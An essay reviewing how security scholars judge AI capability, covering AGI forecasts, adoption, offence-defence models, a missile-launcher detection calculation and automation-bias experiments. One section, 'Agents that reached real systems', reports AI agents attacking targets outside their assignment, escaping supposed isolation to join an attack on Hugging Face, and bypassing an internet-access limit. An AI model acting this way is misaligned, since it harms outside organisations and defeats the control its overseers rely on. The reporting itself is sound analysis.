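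Testing has made some strategists more careful about explaining why models behave as they do. In *Large Language Models Are What We Make of Them* (2024), Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds wrote that if a model escalated in a crisis, its training data must have been more escalatory than its makers wanted. They added that a model instructed to de-escalate would try to do so, and that models could not reason strategically. Two years later, after tests that produced 380,000 answers, the same three strategists and their partners at Scale AI wrote that they could not explain why models differ, because developers do not disclose how they train them.

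The experiments have also raised some doubt about Payne's 2018 prediction that machines would lack the human tendency to gamble when facing a loss. GPT-5.2 took its greatest risks when it was about to lose. This resembles the human tendency, but a player without feelings would do the same in a game where the loser gets nothing and has no turns left to recover. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a version of the game in which a narrow defeat is better than a nuclear war.

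League and Dawson have proposed an experiment that would use one fixed version of one model in one scenario, and vary whether the players choose from a menu or write their own moves, and whether they receive a goal or set their own. They estimate it would need only a few hundred runs. If Payne's games had included those four combinations, much of the argument about them would have been unnecessary.

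## 2025–2026: The dispute over general AI

Shortly before Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI told him that general AI would arrive before the term ended. General AI, also called AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. That July, a senator introduced a bill that would require the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on general AI. Michael Horowitz had left the subject out of his 2018 article, but by 2025 security scholars could hardly avoid it, and they disagreed about whether to believe the forecasts.

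Sceptics usually combined two claims. The capability claim is that current AI is too limited for general AI to be near. The adoption claim is that a country gains power from AI mainly by using it widely, so building the best model first matters less. Either could be true without the other, and events since 2025 have weakened the capability claim much more than the adoption one.

### Horowitz and Kahn on adoption

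Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, wrote in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) that the most advanced language models "still face many of the same challenges they faced in 2022". They listed shallow reasoning, trouble with unfamiliar cases, a lack of long-term memory, the models' inability to keep learning or monitor their own thinking, and hallucinations (confident false statements). They considered GPT-5, which OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier, a normal improvement. They thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was unlikely to be imminent.

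Horowitz and Kahn used historical examples to support the adoption claim. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes had no power outlets until many years later, and no country captured the market for electricity. The German Nicolaus Otto invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford was the first to dominate the car market because it had better manufacturing methods. Horowitz and Kahn thought China's government understood the importance of adoption, since it wanted AI to be widely used in particular industries by 2027. They also cited industry surveys in which 88% of AI pilot projects never reached everyday use.

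Their examples are all technologies that needed wide use to matter, but a few atomic bombs were enough to change American power in 1945. Whether AI is more like electricity or the bomb depends partly on what it can do, so a very large jump in capability would weaken the adoption claim too.

### Lindsay and Kahn on judgement and oversight

Jon Lindsay and Avi Goldfarb had argued that human judgement becomes more valuable as AI makes prediction easier. In his 2023 article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay granted that AI seemed to have reached a watershed. His argument rests on the conditions in which AI works and does not depend on the models being weak. Commercial AI has plenty of data, many chances to practise and courts that enforce the rules, while wars are rare, confusing and lawless. He expected armed forces to use AI mostly in settings with more shared rules and institutions,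 and noted that espionage and cyber operations depend on such institutions.

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) made a much stronger claim about capability than he had two years earlier, putting the chance that general AI would appear in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He defined general AI as a single system that exceeds people in all areas, and he accepted that AI would beat them at many particular tasks. His main reason came from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay argued that a language model has no stake in the world and cannot make the moral or institutional commitments needed to decide what a war is for.

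That reason does not support a near-zero probability for every kind of general AI. A chess program can win without caring about the result. Likewise, if general AI means the ability to do most intellectual work, a machine might achieve it without caring about anything. If general AI also requires commitment, Lindsay's estimate follows largely from his definition. Strategists would still have to plan for a machine that did nearly all office work, even if it had no commitments.

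Lindsay also argued that AI companies, defence contractors and officials all benefit from exaggeration. This is a good reason to discount their forecasts, but it cannot show that general AI is far away.

Kahn's own essay appeared the same day, also from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania institute that Horowitz directs. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) worried that AI would work well enough for people to stop checking it. She argued that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security and even make matters worse. For example, the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the computer flies it more reliably. She conceded that companies were outgrowing benchmarks faster than anyone could devise better ones. Unlike Lindsay's warning, which would become harder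 to defend as AI improves, hers becomes more important.

### Brundage, Kreps, Fearon and Zweibelson

In September 2025 Perry World House and the research institute RAND published a set of papers on general AI, with Horowitz among the editors. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each chose their own definition of general AI, and their predictions of when it would arrive differed by decades. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage had tested GPT-2's news stories together in 2019. Kreps thought that full general AI was 15 to 30 years away, although systems with some of its properties might arrive sooner. Brundage, who had since left OpenAI, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

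Brundage reasoned that large networks with enough data and computing power had repeatedly beaten systems built on hand-written knowledge. Developers then began to train language models by trial and error on hard problems, as DeepMind had done with AlphaGo. He thought this method could take AI well past human ability in any field where the model gets feedback on its answers. He also forecast that AI would probably be superhuman in almost all of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025.

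Brundage and Lindsay agree more than their dates suggest. Both hold that AI does best where it can practise and see whether it succeeded. Programming and network intrusion allow this because each attempt clearly works or fails, but a general cannot fight the same war repeatedly. They disagree about how much important work resembles programming.

Kreps expected general AI to help governments by simulating how a crisis might unfold. Her fellow contributor James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that because nobody has real data on events such as nuclear escalation, it would be hard to tell whether a machine's forecasts were good or badly misleading.

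Fearon tried to avoid the question of dates. He wanted his argument to hold for anything from current models to superintelligence, so he looked for things no computer could do. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a route of attack, no machine can predict the choice before the order goes out. A machine might design an excellent drone, but people would still have to build factories and train units to use it. Destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once would take thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. He concluded that even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade North Korea, whose population is 7% of America's. The argument depends on keeping the computers that control nuclear weapons off outside networks, and Fearon admitted he had no answer to a machine able to brainwash the people who run them.

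Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, called existing AI "quite limited" but expected AI to surpass people within a decade. These views are compatible, because a weak technology can improve quickly. He reasoned that once a model could write a good doctoral dissertation, a thousand copies of it could write a thousand dissertations, and developers could use the findings to build a better model. But research also needs experiments, chips and money, which extra copies of a model do not supply.

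Zweibelson also relied heavily on technology executives. The highest score he cited on a test of expert knowledge was one that Elon Musk had announced for Grok 4 in July 2025, seven months before the article appeared. He misread a survey, too. He wrote that one in three AI experts in a 2012–13 poll expected AI to harm or eliminate humanity, but the experts had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Horowitz made the same kind of mistake with a survey in 2018.

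### Whether Horowitz changed his mind

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) returned to his 2018 approach of setting general AI aside and discussing algorithms that complete a specific task, such as spotting a missile launch. He defined general AI as AI that can follow broad instructions and design its own algorithms to solve new problems. Coding agents already partly fit the category he left out, since they can take a loosely worded goal and write the programs they need.

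Horowitz cited a 2017 survey to show how much specialists disagreed about the pace of progress. The average respondent expected AI to do mathematical research in about 45 years, and answers ranged from about 15 to almost 85. A 2023 survey by the same researchers, which gave much earlier dates, was already available. About seven months after Horowitz's article, OpenAI published 722 maths papers written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

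His view of adoption changed more. In 2018 he could not say whether AI would spread quickly. In 2026 he proposed that people first trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally learn roughly what it can do. A military that adopts AI quickly in the early period could therefore make itself less safe. He still held that leadership in technology is "less than half the battle" for military power.

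In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview that May, he said the Pentagon had been slow to expand proven uses of AI and should move faster. He also said that a chatbot trained on internet data would not help anyone spot a Russian missile launch faster. That point about specialised data remains sound. His 2025 essay with Kahn was therefore the exception in his work, because in it he forecast that superintelligence was not close.

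The table separates the two claims in each text.

| Text | How capable is AI? | Does adoption decide national power? |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn (2025) | It has many of the weaknesses of 2022 | Largely yes |
| Lindsay (2023) | Impressive in commerce | Partly, but war lacks the conditions that AI needs |
| Lindsay (2025) | Good at particular tasks, without judgement | Not necessarily. Armies may waste money on AI and neglect people |
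| Kahn (2025) | Good enough for people to trust it too much | It matters, but careless adoption is dangerous |
| Kreps (2025) | General AI is 15 to 30 years away | She makes no such claim |
| Brundage (2025) | Better than people at most computer work by the end of 2027 | Use will lag behind ability, but rivalry will force the pace |
| Fearon (2025) | His argument holds at any level | It helps industry and conventional forces, but does not cancel nuclear deterrence |
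| Zweibelson (2026) | Limited now, beyond people within a decade | No. Getting general AI first matters most |
| Horowitz (2026) | He considers single tasks only | Largely yes |

### The capability claim after a year

"Shallow reasoning" has held up least well of the AI weaknesses that Horowitz and Kahn listed. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, two months before their essay, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and QbitAI (September 2026) reported that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate strong models. Part of the gain may come from corrections to the problems, because Epoch AI (June 2026) wrote in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that it had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

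The claim that models fail on unfamiliar cases has also weakened. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7%, compared with a best score of about 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March. Astra scored 99.9% when the testers used software with OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison and does not claim that Astra is general AI. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that better software around a model can partly make up for its poor memory.

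Other evidence favours the sceptics. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The test was very small, but unlike FrontierMath, it measured how well AI handles problems without known answers. The benchmark scores also do not show whether a model can keep learning on the job, as a new employee does.

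Brundage was too early about mathematics, since the best FrontierMath score in 2025 was about 41%. But AI systems beat the benchmark's hardest tier within nine months of his deadline. His larger forecast has almost 15 months left, and it is much harder to meet because most office work has no set answers to check it against.

The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with OpenAI's safety filters off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

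### Agents that reached real systems

Some agents also got into real networks that summer. METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the July attack on Hugging Face. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that the company had set up those tests wrongly and that the breaches dated back to April. In September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a limit on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, and the company paused training of its top models (Press Trust of India, September 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

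These cases are strong evidence that current AI can carry out long, complicated operations, at least in hacking. They also fit Lindsay's 2023 expectation that AI would be more useful in cyber operations than on a battlefield. But the agents were being tested or trained, and nobody had defended their targets as a military would defend its own networks. Fearon's argument also largely holds, since a computer with no outside connection is much harder to reach than a test environment with a badly set limit. However, the incidents show that people can wrongly believe they have isolated a system.

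They pose more of a problem for Horowitz. On the podcast he complained that people treat military experiments and prototypes as signs of danger, when he sees a problem found in testing as "the system working". He was talking about the Pentagon, which has its own procedures, but at OpenAI and Anthropic the testing itself caused the harm.

They also support the sceptics in a way that few of them predicted. Horowitz and Kahn had expected weak reasoning and poor integration to hold AI back. But Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was allowed to do, and OpenAI withheld the model for that reason.

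### What the adoption figures can show

American firms are adopting AI much more slowly than benchmark scores are rising. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on two readings of the same Census Bureau question, taken from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026). Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months.

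Use does not always produce results, either. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37% while more large companies expanded their use of agents. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

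Each figure has limits. A share of firms gives a bakery the same weight as a bank. McKinsey's 37% is the share of companies with any effect, so it would not change if the effect doubled at each of them. Companies may also pass their savings on to customers, which would help the economy without raising profits. Spending has grown much faster than the Census figure. Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026) cited one source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July.

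The figures support the view that adoption lags behind capability, but Horowitz and Kahn made the stronger claim that adoption decides national power. To show that, researchers would need to compare countries that have similar models but use them to different degrees, and see which gained economically or militarily. Surveys of American businesses don't allow that comparison. Horowitz and Kahn's best support remains the history of earlier technologies.

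Hacking may be an exception to the pattern. An intelligence agency could gain a great deal by giving a strong model to a few dozen specialists, regardless of how widely the rest of the country had adopted AI. The adoption claim also assumes that somebody decides to put AI to use, but nobody had decided to use OpenAI's agents against Hugging Face.

### Trusting the laboratories too much

Despite the sceptics' mistakes, scholars have reason to doubt the AI companies' forecasts too. In August 2025, for example, seven months after his promise to Trump, Altman said that AGI was "not a useful concept".

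The companies' reports on present capabilities need checking too. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Anthropic said the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, but it used its own models to make the ratings. It also announced that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (*The New York Times*, September 2026) then reported that a Copenhagen group said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

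AI specialists are also divided, so technical training does not settle the dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that an expert panel's median date for general AI was 2050, on a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century. That is much later than Brundage's date, but it is hard to reconcile with a probability near zero for 2041.

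Independent measurements can also be misleading when a model reaches the top of the scale, as Claude Mythos Preview did on METR's time-horizon tasks. Anthropic (June 2026) wrote that if the trend holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. By then, the trend had already reached the range where METR does not trust its own numbers. If the starting value is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date shifts by one doubling time, about four months at Anthropic's rate. The forecast also concerns tasks that a model completes only half the time, and a commander would want to know about the failures.

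## How much capability judgement a strategist needs

Payne, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Frameworks and the Geopolitics of AI*, asked whether AI has changed world politics so much that scholars must rethink how they explain it, and whether academic debate can keep up with the technology well enough to help policymakers. The five contributors wrote separate short essays for the *RUSI Journal*. They and other scholars who have taken up these questions disagree about how much machine learning a security scholar should know.

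### What scholars say strategists should learn

Joe Burton of Lancaster University wrote in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines* that scholars of AI should "spend as much time reading computer science journals as IR [international relations] ones". He wanted to keep existing theory, and thought the security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own safety and frightens its neighbours into arming too, was as useful for AI as for older weapons. But he thought scholars were neglecting threats that computer scientists knew well, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker slips corrupted examples into a model's training data. Computer scientists had written a great deal about how to do it, but almost nobody had written about its political causes and consequences. A security scholar who understood the method could ask who has access to the photographs used to train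 a rival's targeting model, and whether the rival would treat tampering with them as spying or as an attack.

Burton's reading list has a practical flaw, because machine-learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences or post it online. The papers on AlexNet, the transformer and GPT-3 all came out that way, so a scholar who read only journals would have learned of them late. Reading also gives a scholar only what Collins and Evans call primary source knowledge, which falls well short of a specialist's. Burton partly answered this objection by urging scholars to work with people in other disciplines, including linguists, psychologists and economists.

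Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen, in Baele and Bukhari's collection, agreed that AI is hard to predict, because models are opaque and attackers can tamper with them. They concluded that scholars should study the organisations that build and adopt AI, because they expect the decisive changes to come from them. For example, the American armed forces treat cyberspace as a domain of war, like land or sea. Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen trace that choice to the views of Air Force and intelligence officials in the 1990s and 2000s. They recommended describing security problems in terms of information, such as how it moves and how uncertain it is, so that the analysis does not depend on one machine.

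This is good advice for questions about budgets, careers and legal authority, but it works less well when a machine's ability determines how much an organisation's habits matter. Officers' training and rivalries will shape what happens if they have to interpret every answer a system gives, but will matter less if the system can do the whole job. Jensen himself later helped run large tests of the advice language models give in a crisis.

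Watts's *Why International Relations Scholars Should Approach AI with Caution* discusses whether existing theories can explain AI's effect on geopolitics. Caution protects scholars against exaggerated claims about AI, but it protects them less against underestimating AI, because saying "AI cannot do this" sounds careful even though it is often harder to support than saying that it can.

Horowitz and Kahn (2020) wrote *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom* for officials, who have less time to read than scholars do. They recalled that New York's city council had voted in 2017 to set up a task force on the algorithms the city used. One member said of the algorithms, "I don't know what it is. I don't know how it works." Horowitz and Kahn feared that national security officials were in the same position, and so would not know which questions to ask and might be overconfident about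 what was feasible.

They thought officials should understand the basic principles of AI, have a realistic idea of how it is developing, and know its hazards. These include biased or poisoned data, systems that fail in conditions their designers did not anticipate, and people's tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. They also thought officials should follow what other countries are doing with AI, and stop thinking of it as a component that engineers add to an existing weapon.

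Horowitz and Kahn put the hazards first. That prepared officials well for an image classifier that might mistake a tractor for a tank, but less well for GPT-3, which OpenAI released about five months later and which surprised people by how much it could do. To anticipate GPT-3, an official would have needed the item about AI's development, which specialists also find hard.

### Changing the assumption

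A strategist can work out how much technical knowledge an argument needs by changing its assumption about what AI can do and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The strategist first writes the assumption as a number or a plain condition, such as "the software finds nine tanks in ten" or "a model cannot work out what a rival intends", then replaces it with a much weaker version and a much stronger one, even if neither seems likely.

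If a strategist's conclusion holds across the whole range of AI capability, the strategist can defend it without judging how good AI is. If the conclusion changes, the strategist should find the level of capability at which it does, then ask specialists whether AI is above or below that level and how long it will stay there.

Brodie's case for deterrence passes this test, since it held for bombs far more powerful than he thought possible. Payne's argument in *I, Warbot* does not, because his reason for leaving strategy to people is much weaker if machines can judge intentions about as well as people can. He would have known in 2021 to watch for that ability, though nobody could have told him when language models would pass tests of it.

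A weakness of the test is that authors can vary only the assumptions they have noticed. Goldfarb and Lindsay considered cheaper and better prediction very carefully, but they did not give the same care to the assumption that people would have to supply the judgement.

### When AI favours the attacker

Payne predicted in 2018 that AI would favour the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) also examined the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, but without assuming a particular level of AI capability. Many scholars think states fear each other more, and fight more readily, when attacking is easy, although others argue that easy attack can sometimes make war less likely.

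Some earlier definitions treated the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needed $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, it would need $6 million to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what happens to this balance when both sides spend more. AI makes this a practical question because it often works like extra spending. A program that searches software for flaws costs little to copy, so each side can search far more.

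Attackers look for zero-days, flaws that the software's developers and users have not yet discovered. Suppose a program contains $N$ flaws, of which the attacker finds $A$ and the defender finds $D$, each at random. The defender has found a share $D/N$ of all the flaws and repairs them, so the attacker can expect to have

$$A\left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

flaws left to use. If both sides make the same effort $x$, this becomes $x(1 - x/N)$, which rises until each side finds half the flaws and then falls to nothing.

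The table gives the results of this formula for ten flaws and of Garfinkel and Dafoe's formulas for two other attacks, an invasion and a missile attack on a ship. The invasion takes place along a front with ten points. An attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and one unit is the largest force that can usefully fight there. In the missile attack, each defending missile has an even chance of stopping its target, and every attacking missile that gets through hits the ship.

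| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker can use | Force that breaks through the front | Missiles that hit the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the first two cases, extra effort by both sides initially helps the attacker, because the defender's coverage has gaps. Later it helps the defender, who can eventually cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the Allied landings in Normandy would have gone worse with much larger forces on both sides, because Germany could have held every beach it thought plausible. Missile defence does not shift in the defender's favour in this way. A ship could not surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way and destroy one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it plausible but far from certain that a large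 enough swarm of defensive drones could cover all the airspace around a target, since drones can hover, coordinate and attack several opponents in turn.

Their argument has held up because it does not depend on a forecast. They wrote in 2019 that people still found flaws that automated tools missed. AI agents have since broken into real networks, but that changes only which row of the table applies. A strategist who wants to know whether AI favours hackers should ask whether defenders can find most of the flaws in their own software, and find them faster than programmers add new ones.

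Garfinkel and Dafoe also considered cases where the two sides do not search independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If the two searches were identical, the attacker would find no flaw that the defender had missed, however many flaws there were.

The model is less realistic about repairs because it treats every flaw the defender finds as fixed. A small water company may leave a known flaw open for years because it has nobody to install the update. Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen's advice to study organisations is most useful here, and it would stay just as useful however much the search tools improved.

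### Twenty missile launchers

A strategist might ask whether AI will let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear missiles before the enemy can launch them. Suppose the enemy has 20 mobile launchers. The attacker's software finds each one with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the attacker destroys every launcher it finds. The chance that at least one survives is

$$1 - p^{20}.$$

If an attacker's software finds each of 20 launchers independently with probability $p$, the chance that it misses at least one is 88% when $p$ is 0.90, 50% when it is about 0.966, 18% when it is 0.99, and 2% when it is 0.999. An attacker whose software finds nine launchers in ten can therefore expect retaliation, while one whose software finds 999 in a thousand will probably avoid it. The strategist needs to know roughly where $p$ falls, but not how many layers the classifier has or how its engineers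 trained it.

The enemy could cancel out a tenfold fall in the software's miss rate by building ten times as many launchers. With 200 launchers and a $p$ of 0.999, the formula again gives an 18% chance that at least one survives.

The strategist can then ask what evidence supports the claimed value of $p$. To be 95% confident that software finds at least 90% of launchers, testers need 29 trials in a row without a miss. For 99% they need 299, and for 99.9% they need 2,995. It is hard to see how an army could run 3,000 realistic trials against an enemy trying hard to hide, so a strategist has good reason to doubt anyone who claims 99.9%.

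All this assumes that the software's misses are unrelated. Human analysts might come close to that, since one may overlook a launcher under a bridge while another mistakes one for a lorry. Copies of a learned model share the same weights, so a decoy or a pattern of paint that fools one copy will probably fool them all. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the enemy has found a trick that defeats the whole system. The chance that at least one launcher survives becomes

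$$0.05 + 0.95\,(1 - p^{20}).$$

| Chance of finding each launcher | At least one of 20 survives | With a 5% chance of a trick that hides them all | Trials needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 88% | 88% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 18% | 22% | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2% | 7% | 2,995 |

The trick makes no visible difference to a mediocre system, but it accounts for most of the danger in an excellent one. Improving ordinary accuracy cannot bring the chance that any launchers survive below 5%. The trick would also make the retaliation worse, because it would leave the enemy with all 20 launchers. When software that finds 99% of launchers misses any without the trick, it misses only one about nine times out of ten.

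A strategist who pictures AI as a very good human analyst would have no reason to add the extra 5%. Strategists need technical literacy to see that learned systems can fail together. Slayton found a similar gap in the missile defence debate, where software received little attention.

Literacy also guards against the less obvious mistake of relying on an average success rate. If the trials had included the trick 5% of the time, the engineers would report an average of about 94%. A strategist who put 0.94 into the first formula would get a 71% chance that at least one launcher survives, when the correct figure is 22%. A system that misses one launcher now and then can have the same average as one that occasionally misses all of them. The strategist has to ask the engineers whether the misses came singly or together, and whether the tests included an opponent trying to fool the system.

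The 5% is invented, and nobody can measure the chance of an undiscovered trick, but a strategist can vary it like any other assumption. If $p$ is 0.99, raising the chance of such a trick from 1% to 20% raises the chance that at least one launcher survives from 19% to 35%.

The strategist must also judge how much risk a leader would accept, and knowledge of AI does not help with that. If no leader would attack while there was a 2% chance of losing a city, deterrence holds in every row of the table, and the accuracy of the software matters much less. But a leader who expected the enemy to strike first might accept even a 22% chance. Wohlstetter and Brodie disagreed about much the same thing after the engineers had supplied their figures.

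### How a little knowledge can mislead

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether learning more about AI always improves people's judgement of it, in a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it about right. Relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies is called automation bias, and rejecting its advice when it deserves to be followed is called algorithm aversion.

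Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could keep their answer or switch. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still going through testing and training. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

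The researchers measured each person's background in AI with quiz questions and questions about programming, use of AI applications and how much they had heard about AI. They then estimated how likely people with different backgrounds were to switch after advice from an AI.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
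| Experience of AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

On every measure, people in the middle were the most willing to follow the machine. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

The experiment is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it first appears. Switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, little better than tossing a coin, so they had some reason to listen to an adviser. Few people were at the top of the scale, with only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answering both quiz questions correctly, so the fall at the right of the table depends partly on a fitted curve. The researchers also did not teach anyone about AI, so something else associated with a middling background may explain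 the peak.

Identifying aircraft in seven seconds is also very different from writing an article on deterrence, but the pattern is still a warning for scholars. Someone who has read one primer may know enough to trust a claim that a complete beginner would have questioned.

The same task produced a more encouraging result at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave it to 236 cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.

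Cadets also paid attention to how well the researchers said they had tested the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the testing was described as extensive and in 4.6% when it was not. The public switched about equally often in both cases, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to the cadets. The strategist in the launcher example should ask for the same kind of information about testing.

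Kahn and her co-authors do not claim to have proved that training made the difference, and other explanations are possible. Cadets had scored 77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public, and ChatGPT had come out in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. But in the same analysis, background in AI did not predict who would follow bad advice. The cause could therefore be military training, the selection of cadets or the date of the survey, and the experiment cannot show that knowledge of AI made people less likely to follow bad advice.

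Training had no visible effect on the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. Cadets kept their own answer despite correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, although some of these people may have been confident in their answer rather than distrustful of the machine. This mistake can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its answer.

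Security professionals and technical specialists can also disagree about whole fields. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reported that 70% of those surveyed said AI already meaningfully raises the risk of biological weapons. One of the project's contributors usually found less agreement with this among people who build biological models.

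### Ways to borrow expertise

Few strategists will train a model, so most will need to get some of their technical knowledge from others. The most direct way is to write with a specialist. A specialist co-author can correct a basic error like the one about supervised learning in *Algorithms at War* before publication, and can show what a model does after a little extra work, as Andrew Lohn did for CSET's study of propaganda.

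The evidence for joint work is a handful of cases like these, with no comparison between papers that had a specialist author and those that didn't. Lohn knew a great deal about computing, but his joint forecast with Musser still greatly overstated the coming slowdown. A specialist is probably most useful early, when the authors are listing their assumptions. A technical reader of a finished draft can correct its numbers but may not notice a possibility that everyone left out.

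Governments can place a specialist on a senior official's staff instead. In their 2020 article, Horowitz and Kahn supported this but thought it was not enough, because specialists cannot be everywhere and more and more decisions will involve AI. They wanted officials to take short courses as well, and praised one that Georgetown's CSET ran for congressional staff. They also suggested war games, handbooks and a basic introduction to programming, among other things.

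Primers and handbooks are the cheapest of these options, and a good one, such as Ioana Puscas's for diplomats, can teach the vocabulary in an afternoon. Horowitz and Kahn offered no evidence that people judge AI better after reading one, and their later experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do. Primers also go out of date, though one would probably stay useful longer if it taught readers what to ask about a test, such as which model the testers used, how many times they ran it and whether anyone tried to fool the model.

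In *An AI-Ready Military Workforce* (2023), Iain Cruickshank, a researcher at West Point, compared the AI skills an army needs to its medical skills. Every soldier learns first aid, medics and nurses know more, and a few surgeons know most. In his scheme, ordinary users should be able to notice when a system is going wrong. Technicians adjust models and check them against new data, a smaller group with master's degrees builds solutions to local problems, and a very small number are full experts. He warned against training too many experts, because they are expensive and would lose their skills if they seldom used them.

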